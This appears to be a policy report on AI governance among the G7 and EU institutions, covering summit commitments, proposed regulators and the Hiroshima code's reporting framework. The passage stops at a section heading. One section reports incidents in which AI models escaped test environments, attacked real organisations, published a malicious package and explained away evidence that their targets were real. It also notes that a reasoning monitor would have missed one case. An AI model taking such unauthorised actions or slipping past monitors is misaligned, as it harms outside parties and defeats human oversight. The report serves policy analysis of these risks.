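# Prospects for AI governance agreements among the G7 and the European Union's institutions

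## The G7, the EU's institutions and what restricting superintelligence means

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum in which the governments of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy. The European Union (EU), a union of 27 states with its own law-making institutions, also takes part. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code for AI developers, and the EU has a binding law, the AI Act. Neither prohibits building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. During 2026, a growing number of governments asked for tighter control of the most capable AI systems. Whether they can agree on such controls depends partly on what the G7 and the EU have the power to decide and partly on what a restriction would cover.

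### The G7

Six countries founded the group in 1975 to discuss inflation and the recession that followed an oil embargo, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the other members suspended it for annexing Crimea. The G7 has no charter or secretariat, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. One member holds the presidency for a calendar year, sets the agenda and hosts the summit. Ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, called sherpas, negotiate most of the substance beforehand. The presidency rotates in the order France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, according to *The G7*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. France held it in 2026, so the United States has it in 2027 and the United Kingdom should follow in 2028.

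The G7 has no procedural guidelines, according to *About G7*, an explainer on a site for G7 and G20 documents. Without a voting rule, the leaders work by consensus, so a text becomes a G7 text only if all of them accept it. They can also record a disagreement in the text. In 2017, President Donald Trump would not commit the United States to the Paris Agreement on climate, and the other members singled the country out in the final communiqué, which CFR describes as an unusual step. In 2025 and 2026, the leaders issued no joint communiqué, only separate statements on particular subjects.

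CFR describes the EU as a full participant in the G7 since 1981, while *About G7* describes it as an observer. In practice, the presidents of the European Council and the Commission sit with the national leaders, but the EU never holds the rotating G7 presidency. France, Germany and Italy belong to both the G7 and the EU. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are not bound by EU law, but their companies must follow it for what they sell in the EU.

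### The EU's institutions

The European Commission is the EU's executive. Its 27 commissioners, one from each member state, propose nearly all EU laws and enforce many of them. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and an EU order to hold back such a model would most likely start there.

The Commission cannot pass an ordinary law alone. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union must both adopt its proposal, and they usually amend it first. EU citizens elect the Parliament's 720 members every five years. In the Council, often called the Council of ministers, each national government has one seat. On most subjects the Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can block a law under that rule, which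 is the EU's biggest difference from the G7. But three G7 members, France, Germany and Italy, could block an AI law with the help of one other government. A blocking minority needs at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have a little under half.

The European Council, which is separate from the Council of the EU, brings together the member states' heads of state or government. It sets the EU's general direction, normally by consensus, and passes no laws. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is not part of the EU, but it has its own AI treaty.

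### Soft law, regulations and treaties

Soft law, which includes G7 statements and the Hiroshima code, consists of commitments that states or companies announce but no court can enforce. Governments keep many of these commitments. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), an analysis from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, puts G7 members' compliance with their AI and quantum computing commitments at 74%, and with the 2025 summit's AI, quantum and digital commitments at 91%. But the leaders wrote those commitments themselves and could leave out anything they disliked, so high compliance is weak evidence that a government would keep a promise to hold back its own leading companies.

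An EU regulation is law in every member state from the day it applies, without any national parliament having to pass it. The AI Act is a regulation that courts can enforce, and authorities can fine companies that break it.

A treaty binds states to one another under international law. Governments usually sign first and become bound later, when they ratify the treaty, and many constitutions require the legislature to approve ratification. States that don't join have no obligations under the treaty. No international police force makes members comply, so the treaty has to specify how they will detect violations and how they may respond. The EU can join treaties in its own name.

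The G7 can produce only soft law, so a binding limit across all seven countries would require either a treaty or matching laws, with an EU regulation covering France, Germany and Italy and national statutes covering the other four.

### Frontier models, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This year's frontier models will be ordinary in a year or two, so lawmakers who want to regulate the frontier look for something they can measure. The AI Act uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

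Superintelligence has no agreed threshold. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that AI companies define it in several ways but that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. One executive she interviewed set the threshold at the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written about systems "1000x smarter" than people in every field. A model could reach the first level and remain far below the second, so the parties to a treaty would have to choose which threshold to use.

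Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, whereas superintelligence is a level of ability. The worry is that better models speed up the research that yields still better models, leaving people less time at each turn to notice and correct problems. Self-improvement comes in degrees, from models that write code for human researchers to models that run the whole cycle. Wang, whom Giella quotes, finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control over the "fully unconstrained" kind, which leaves open whether some constrained form would be acceptable.

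In US government documents since the autumn of 2026, "Super Intelligence" may simply mean AI. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, though not statutes. It uses the definition of AI in existing US law, which includes any machine-based system, even a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, observed that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition,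 a period that ended in late November.

Usage has been uneven since. Giella found federal web pages that used both terms in early December, and California's governor ordered his state's agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". A US official who offers talks on "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, but a foreign counterpart could easily understand this as an offer to discuss limits on machines that surpass humans. The risk for diplomacy is that the two sides think they have agreed when they haven't.

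### Four things "restriction" can mean

Testing before release is the mildest demand. Developers give evaluators access to a finished model so they can look for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public gets it. In the United States this was still voluntary in mid-2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a June order encouraged developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Other governments wanted more. In September the President of Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose signatories asked for mandatory testing and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They did not specify what should follow a bad result. Unless somebody can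 refuse or delay the release, a testing rule only provides information. It also leaves a company free to keep using the model internally.

A conditional pause stops an activity until a stated condition is met. Brakel (2026) gives an example in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank. Citing the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until the research to make it safe has been done. This approach is attractive because the limit ends when the reason for it does, and because the developer bears the burden of proof. But it is hard to say who decides that the research is finished, and how a country that pauses can know that its rivals have paused too. To address the second problem, Brakel proposed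 that governments invest in hardware that can verify compliance, with a view to a later deal between China and the United States.

A cap on training limits an input, most plausibly training compute. Before a training run starts, inspectors can in principle estimate its compute, but nobody can reliably predict the finished model's abilities. Compute is only a proxy for those abilities, though. As methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a cap gradually allows more capable models unless someone lowers it. The AI Act lets developers exceed 10^25 operations but gives them additional duties when they do, so that figure is not a cap.

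A prohibition bans a technology outright, with no date or condition for lifting the ban. Giella reported that in early December 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The pause would stop work that companies are doing now, while the ban alone could leave every existing product on sale. However, a developer may learn that a system is superintelligent only after building it. A workable ban would therefore need restrictions that apply earlier, such as a compute cap, mandatory tests during training or a rule on self-improvement.

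### Why governments took this up in 2026

According to Kirton, two events unsettled the G7 leaders in the first half of the year. The first was the release of Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, which exposed how weak the cybersecurity protecting their armed forces, companies and infrastructure was. The second, Kirton says, was an order Trump signed a few days before the June summit that cut off people connected to other G7 members from the best US models. Both events concerned who would have AI or what other people might do with it, while the incidents that came to light over the summer concerned how the models themselves behaved.

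On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

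In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment of its own cases, which by then numbered four. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed some of them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. All four cases arose in exercises the company regularly runs before releasing a model, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a misconfiguration. In seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours, four Claude models got into the systems of real outside organisations.

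In the case that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test how much this mattered, researchers restarted the model from points within the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real changed its behaviour little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

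Assessing its own product, Anthropic found "biased reasoning" (a tendency to read evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue) and "recklessness". It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate separately, with access to staff and further transcripts.

These findings bear directly on the mildest restriction. The harm occurred during testing, so a rule that takes effect at release would not have prevented it. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test machines would have prevented all four cases. The company's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a later simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor, which reads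 a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the talk of a simulation misled it too. Anthropic gave the difficulty of such testing as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable slowing of frontier development.

By 10 September, lawmakers, regulators and UN officials had responded by pressing for tighter safeguards, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026). The joint statement on frontier models listed unauthorised access to real-world systems among the reasons for acting, and 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The next day, AI scientists and executives briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for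 stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three major threats: loss of control, catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. A conditional pause rests on the same reasoning, but Altman left the judgement to the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

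## How G7 summits make AI commitments, and what the 2026 summit agreed

### From an agenda to an adopted text

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, began the cycle by giving the digital ministers four subjects: the security of AI, its adoption by small firms, the resilience and energy use of the digital sector, and the safety of minors online. Officials then spent months negotiating the wording. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) thanked sherpas and negotiators from his office and the foreign and economy ministries, and the French presidency's secretariat, which coordinated their work.

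The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris on 29 May. In their declaration they recognised that AI systems may have design flaws or security holes, and that malicious people may use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Most of the verbs in the declaration, such as "recognize", "acknowledge", "welcome" and "commend", express an opinion without giving anyone a task. On risk assessment, the ministers promised only to start discussions that year on making different assessment frameworks easier to compare.

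At their summit in Evian, France, in June, the leaders adopted nine texts of their own, all unanimously, according to Macron. To get every government to agree, negotiators tend to include phrases that give each one some discretion, such as "as appropriate" or "in accordance with national circumstances". Nobody enforces the texts, though the presidency can call ministers back to work on them until the end of December.

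After the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, ministers followed up within six months on a promise that no member had any reason to break. The leaders' June statement, AI for Prosperity, was largely about getting more businesses and public services to use AI. That December, in Montréal, their industry and digital ministers responded with the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), a set of practical actions to help small and medium-sized firms adopt the technology.

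### How researchers count and score the promises

Analysts at the G7 Research Group in Toronto count the commitments in the leaders' texts, defining a commitment as a specific public promise of future action. A promise to share information and a promise of a billion euros each count as one. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that, by this count, digital commitments made up 47% of the Kananaskis total, after their share had risen at every summit since 2009. The share fell at Evian, which Bitter attributes mainly to the large number of commitments overall and to the wars and economic troubles that dominated the agenda. Bitter argues that the substance of the digital commitments made up for their low number.

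To score compliance, the group selects some of the commitments and checks what each member has done about them by the next summit. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress earns 0, and failure earns −1. The group averages the scores and converts them to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. The 74% that Kirton gives for AI and quantum commitments is therefore an average score of about +0.48, roughly midway between partial and full compliance, and not the share of commitments that members kept.

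The United States scored 76% on those commitments, slightly above the average, and 84% on the Kananaskis digital commitments, below the members' average. Kirton also notes that Trump attended the 2018 and 2025 summits, where the G7 made its pioneering AI commitments, and agreed to all of them. So the US government has a fairly good record of keeping its AI promises to the G7. But a government can get full marks for a promise to share best practices after its officials hold a few meetings, whether or not those meetings make anyone safer.

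### The texts adopted at Evian

The leaders met from 15 to 17 June and issued nine statements, on geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. None was devoted to AI, which was a step back from the Kananaskis summit.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) discusses frontier models in one paragraph. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the G7 cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" "as appropriate". That qualifier lets the group decide how much to do. The leaders also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity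 agencies.

Both tasks went to financial officials. The cyber expert group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors. In October 2025 the UK's finance ministry published a statement (HM Treasury, 2025) in which the group encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and address the cybersecurity risks. At Evian the leaders asked for more work of this kind, taking newer models into account.

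The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) says that research and policy benefit from "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". This concerns the effects of chatbots and recommendation systems on children. The leaders promised to support such research and asked their ministers to assess progress on protecting minors by the end of the year. Bitter quotes the line on evaluations as something they unanimously agreed to do, and without its stated purpose it does look like a plan to test frontier models by common methods. If that line is set aside, Bitter's case for the substance of the Evian commitments rests mostly on a lunch and the cyber expert group's task.

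In the same text, the G7 leaders did use the language of prohibition about AI, calling the ban on child sexual abuse material, online grooming and sexual extortion a "non-negotiable principle" in the development and deployment of AI systems. Agreement was easy because every member already treats such material as a crime and no major AI company wants to sell it. Leading companies are spending heavily to build more capable models, however, and some members would lose a great deal if those were banned.

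Neither text limits how capable a model may be or mentions superintelligence, loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Neither sets a point at which a developer would have to stop or notify a government.

Macron described a further agreement at his press conference. A number of democracies would build "a platform for cooperation" on frontier models, where they would set common standards and share what they learned about security. Ministers would meet in September to finalise it. Macron said the aim was to keep these models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. This aim concerns who gets access to the models, and it could be fully met while companies kept building more powerful ones. The platform appears in neither of the two texts, so it rested on what the leaders had told one another.

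### The lunch with company heads

On 17 June about a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. Company representatives had taken part in a formal session of a G7 summit only once before, at Deauville in 2011, according to Kirton. The US guests included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. France also invited the heads of AI companies from each of the other G7 countries and one from India. Bitter interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members want to depend less on the United States, whose government had forced two Anthropic models offline five days earlier.

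The press could not attend, so the only accounts come from the companies and from people who spoke anonymously. Two of the anonymous sources told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, and to trade chips and critical components with each other while excluding China. He also named cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence as areas for joint work. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, though his office did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

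Altman's and Hassabis's proposals were similar in practice, although Altman's sounds more neutral. Altman asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide expert analysis of capabilities and risks. Axios' *New global order* reported that he also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Hassabis, in the remarks that Axios confirmed, spoke of a US-led standards body working closely with other democracies. OpenAI also expected the United States to lead the forum Altman proposed. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters afterwards that common standards would be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

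Lehane's remark makes the bargain fairly clear. Other governments would accept standards drawn up under US leadership in return for reliable access to US models, perhaps through the trusted partners scheme that leaders discussed at the summit. The companies would keep their foreign customers, and an agreed system of access would make another sudden shutdown less likely. A coalition that kept chips from China would also hold back the companies' main foreign competitors.

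Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI was "both great and could be bad". He also said the United States was leading China. The lunch produced no binding commitments, and The Next Web reported that several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation.

### The regulators that the executives proposed

In June and July the three executives each published a more detailed plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans by the existing agency each man used as a model. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release and wanted the United States to set the terms.

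Amodei's model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. He proposed a US federal agency that could block model releases from the start. Hassabis preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers police their own industry under government supervision. AI companies would fund the AI body, and its reviews would begin as voluntary but could later become a condition for entering the market. Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Only his plan is built around an international body, which would certify countries as well as companies. Countries that failed to meet the standards would risk losing access to frontier models and markets.

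Amodei's plan is the most useful for a government that wants to restrict superintelligence, because it includes the power to block a release. Hassabis's would be easier to start, since companies could join before Congress passed anything, but developers could ignore the reviews until they became compulsory. Altman's extends beyond one country, but its leverage depends on other countries wanting US models, so it would do least against a state able to build its own. As Axios describes them, all three plans control the release of models and access to them. None of the executives proposed a limit on what companies may build.

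The companies have a commercial interest in these designs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process requires, while start-ups and developers of open models would struggle to pay for them. Critics therefore warn of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies help to write safety rules that protect their own position. A single US regime would also spare the companies from different AI rules in each of the 50 states, which Kirton says neither they nor the US government want. Independent testing can still be a good idea, and governments with no stake in these companies have asked for it too. But the companies would lose heavily from a halt to frontier development, so the fact that they don't propose one doesn't show whether it is needed.

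### What ministers did after the summit

Work continued in the autumn, but more slowly than Macron had announced. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), the board would evaluate models before their release. Carney had backed the idea of such a body the week before.

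The main follow-up was an online meeting of the G7 digital ministers on 20 October, with the United States and the EU taking part. It produced a chair's statement on the security of frontier models, which a Japanese news report describes in detail (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). A chair's statement is a weaker form than May's declaration, because the presidency issues it to record a discussion and the members do not adopt it. But its content went further. In May the ministers had written about design flaws, security holes and misuse, and the October statement also listed unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer probably explain the addition.

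The ministers discussed what developers could do to find and reduce risks at every stage of development, including before release. They also saw a need for coordinated sharing of information about risks and incidents. They did not consider stopping development, although Communist members of Japan's parliament had asked their government to press other countries for a pause or a ban.

The ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to link four existing G7 groups that deal with parts of the problem: one under the digital ministers, one made up of national cybersecurity agencies, the finance ministries' cyber expert group, and a cyber group under the foreign ministers. The new group could link them, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affected all their fields, but the ministers did not decide to create it. For everything else, they preferred to use existing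 bodies and the Hiroshima reporting framework. As 春夏冬 points out, that suits Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process and might have to compete for influence in a new organisation.

Some members acted in smaller groups. Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October, during a visit by Solomon to London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). On 9 November Macron brought governments, companies and research groups together to sign a declaration known as the Paris Call. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publish their evaluation findings unless these were sensitive. They also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards"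 set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation, throughout a model's life. The two Evian texts that deal with AI contain nothing comparable.

Few of those leaders signed it, though. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only two G7 governments among the first signatories, Canada and France, alongside Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) shows that the foreign ministers of all seven countries were in Paris on 9 and 10 November, so distance does not explain why the other five governments did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta were not on the first list, which remains open. The two G7 signatories published slightly different wording.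 The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the matters that need immediate results. The same sentence in the Canadian version includes transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but not verification.

On 4 December G7 competition authorities met in Paris to discuss the key inputs into AI, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May the digital ministers had described the subject as competition in computing power, data, energy and talent. If the G7 still hasn't decided on the high-level group when the French presidency ends on 31 December, the United States will choose whether to keep it on the agenda.

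## The Hiroshima AI Process: a voluntary code and public reports

The digital ministers chose to keep using the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. The process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023, when generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) was spreading quickly. In a statement that October, G7 leaders welcomed the guiding principles and the more detailed code of conduct for developers that the process had produced, and promised to review and update both (G7, 2023).

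On 1 December the digital ministers endorsed a package containing the two documents. Habuka and Socol de la Osa call it the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders agreed to, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The principles apply to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, while the code is for organisations that develop it.

The G7 produced the code only five months after the summit, partly because companies rather than governments would have to carry it out, and any company could decline.

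### The code's eleven actions

In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 governments ask organisations to take 11 actions, in proportion to the risks, "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They therefore meant the code as a stopgap, and they let each jurisdiction implement it in its own way.

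The first action, on finding and reducing risks, matters most for dangerous capabilities. Developers should test a system at several checkpoints, particularly before release, and should use independent outsiders as well as their own staff. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The G7 listed risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The mention of models training other models is the closest the code comes to covering recursive self-improvement. But developers promise only to "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate", and the G7 did not describe any test result that should stop a project.

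The code's first action also includes testing in secure environments. The misconfigured exercises in which Claude models attacked real organisations did not meet this standard. Anthropic had been reporting on its practices under the code since 2025, but no one outside the company was responsible for checking its test machines.

Once a system is on the market, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and make it easy for outsiders to report problems, for example by paying bounties. They should publish a report on each significant new release, with details of their evaluations and the results of red-teaming. They should also share information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other developers, governments and the public. The G7 set no deadline for sharing this information and did not define which incidents count, so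 a company that disclosed a serious incident months after discovering it would not clearly have broken the code.

The G7 also asks developers to adopt, publish and regularly update risk management policies, but these need not include a firm rule for stopping development. Developers should protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by storing them securely, restricting access to them and running a programme to detect insider threats. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission, so a theft could defeat a limit even if the developer was obeying it.

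The remaining actions cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research, uses of AI in areas such as health and climate, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

The code comes closest to a prohibition in its introduction, which states that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that, among other things, pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Because this covers development as well as release, a literal reading already rules out building a superintelligence that nobody can control. However, each developer judges for itself whether its risks are substantial, and few will conclude that their most important project is unacceptable.

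### How the reporting framework works

The G7 had promised to develop tools for monitoring the code, and ministers renewed the promise at Trento, Italy, in March 2024. They turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 20 organisations from 10 countries took part in a trial of the reporting framework between July and September 2024. The framework opened on 7 February 2025.

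Under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, an organisation answers questions about its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The first version has 39 questions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from two US research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The questions fall into seven groups: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, internal governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.

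According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, organisations must report at least once a year, answer every question and attest that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for missing a yearly report, giving information the organisation did not believe was accurate, or acting contrary to what it reported. Those rules contain no other penalty. Since OECD staff don't check the substance of the reports, a false answer would probably lead to removal only if a journalist, researcher or employee exposed it. The OECD does not treat listing as proof that an organisation complies with the code.

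### Who reports

The first round produced 25 reports, all in 2025. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's *Browse Reports* page listed another 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, and the OECD (2025) names Google as a participant in the first.

Neither Meta nor xAI, the SpaceX-owned developer of Grok, has reported in either round. Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, has not reported either, although it pledged in May 2026 to do so, according to the OECD (2026). Amazon and SoftBank reported in 2025 and made the same pledge, but neither had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counts 57 organisations that pledged, and fewer than half of them had submitted a report by then. Neither round includes a Chinese company or any organisation listed under the United Kingdom or Italy.

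Most participants don't build frontier models. The 2026 reports include one from the operator of the Paris metro and one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which had also reported in 2025. France had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, more than any other country. The French presidency had hosted the relaunch of the framework, so a government that wants more participants can apparently find them, although none of the ten is a leading model developer.

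The relaunch on 28 May 2026 introduced version 2.0, which the OECD designed particularly for small and medium-sized firms. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI now get different questions. The new form covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. The multiple-choice questions should make reports easier to compare, but they also make it easier to complete a report without revealing much, since a ticked box for external testing doesn't show how hard the testers tried. The OECD plans to analyse the reports that arrived by 1 September, according to its page on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

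### What analysts found in the reports

The OECD's own analysis, from September 2025, was favourable, but it relied on 20 organisations' descriptions of themselves. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the analysis, describes how organisations developing highly capable models set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Several participants said that writing their reports had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

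Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They concluded that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes without giving error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models and one focused on models, so even careful reports could be hard to compare.

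Some of the vagueness came from the form, because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, and a company could answer truthfully without explaining how. Bogen and colleagues also found that some companies under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than others, though they could have given more, and linked to documents they had already published. This is a serious weakness for any future limit on superintelligence, because the companies it would have to cover are among them.

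Participants would dislike making the reports easier to compare. According to the OECD, they strongly object to ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. The concern about honesty is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. But this problem arises because nobody checks the answers. If an auditor could discover hidden weaknesses, companies that admitted theirs would be at less of a disadvantage.

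### When would a developer stop?

The first version of the form had no question about when a developer would halt work on a model. The closest questions were about how an organisation defines unreasonable risk and how it decides whether a system is fit to move beyond development.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI gives a fairly specific answer to the question about risk. It rates models by capability, and it requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks before it can deploy a model rated "High" or further develop one rated "Critical". The rule for "Critical" models is a conditional pause, which goes beyond the G7's code because the code names no capability level and sets no condition on further training.

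Yet OpenAI defines the levels, rates its own models and decides when the safeguards are sufficient. Its answer is based on its *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, calls on OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override that group.

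Events tested the policy in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause is evidence for written thresholds, but at the same time the company began to rewrite the framework that contained them. The OECD can request extra submissions between annual reports, but it has no power to order a pause, prolong one or object to a new threshold.

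Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much less detailed. More than 30 of its 39 answers only refer the reader to pages on the company's website. For example, the entire answer on how Anthropic defines unreasonable risk is a reference to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub. A reader who wanted to know when Anthropic would stop had to find its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable.

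Companies can change the documents their reports link to. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of that policy. Someone who followed the links in the 2025 report after the change could therefore find a weaker promise than the one Anthropic was making when it filed the report. A company that wrote its stopping rule directly into the form would at least leave a dated record for comparison.

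### The Friends Group

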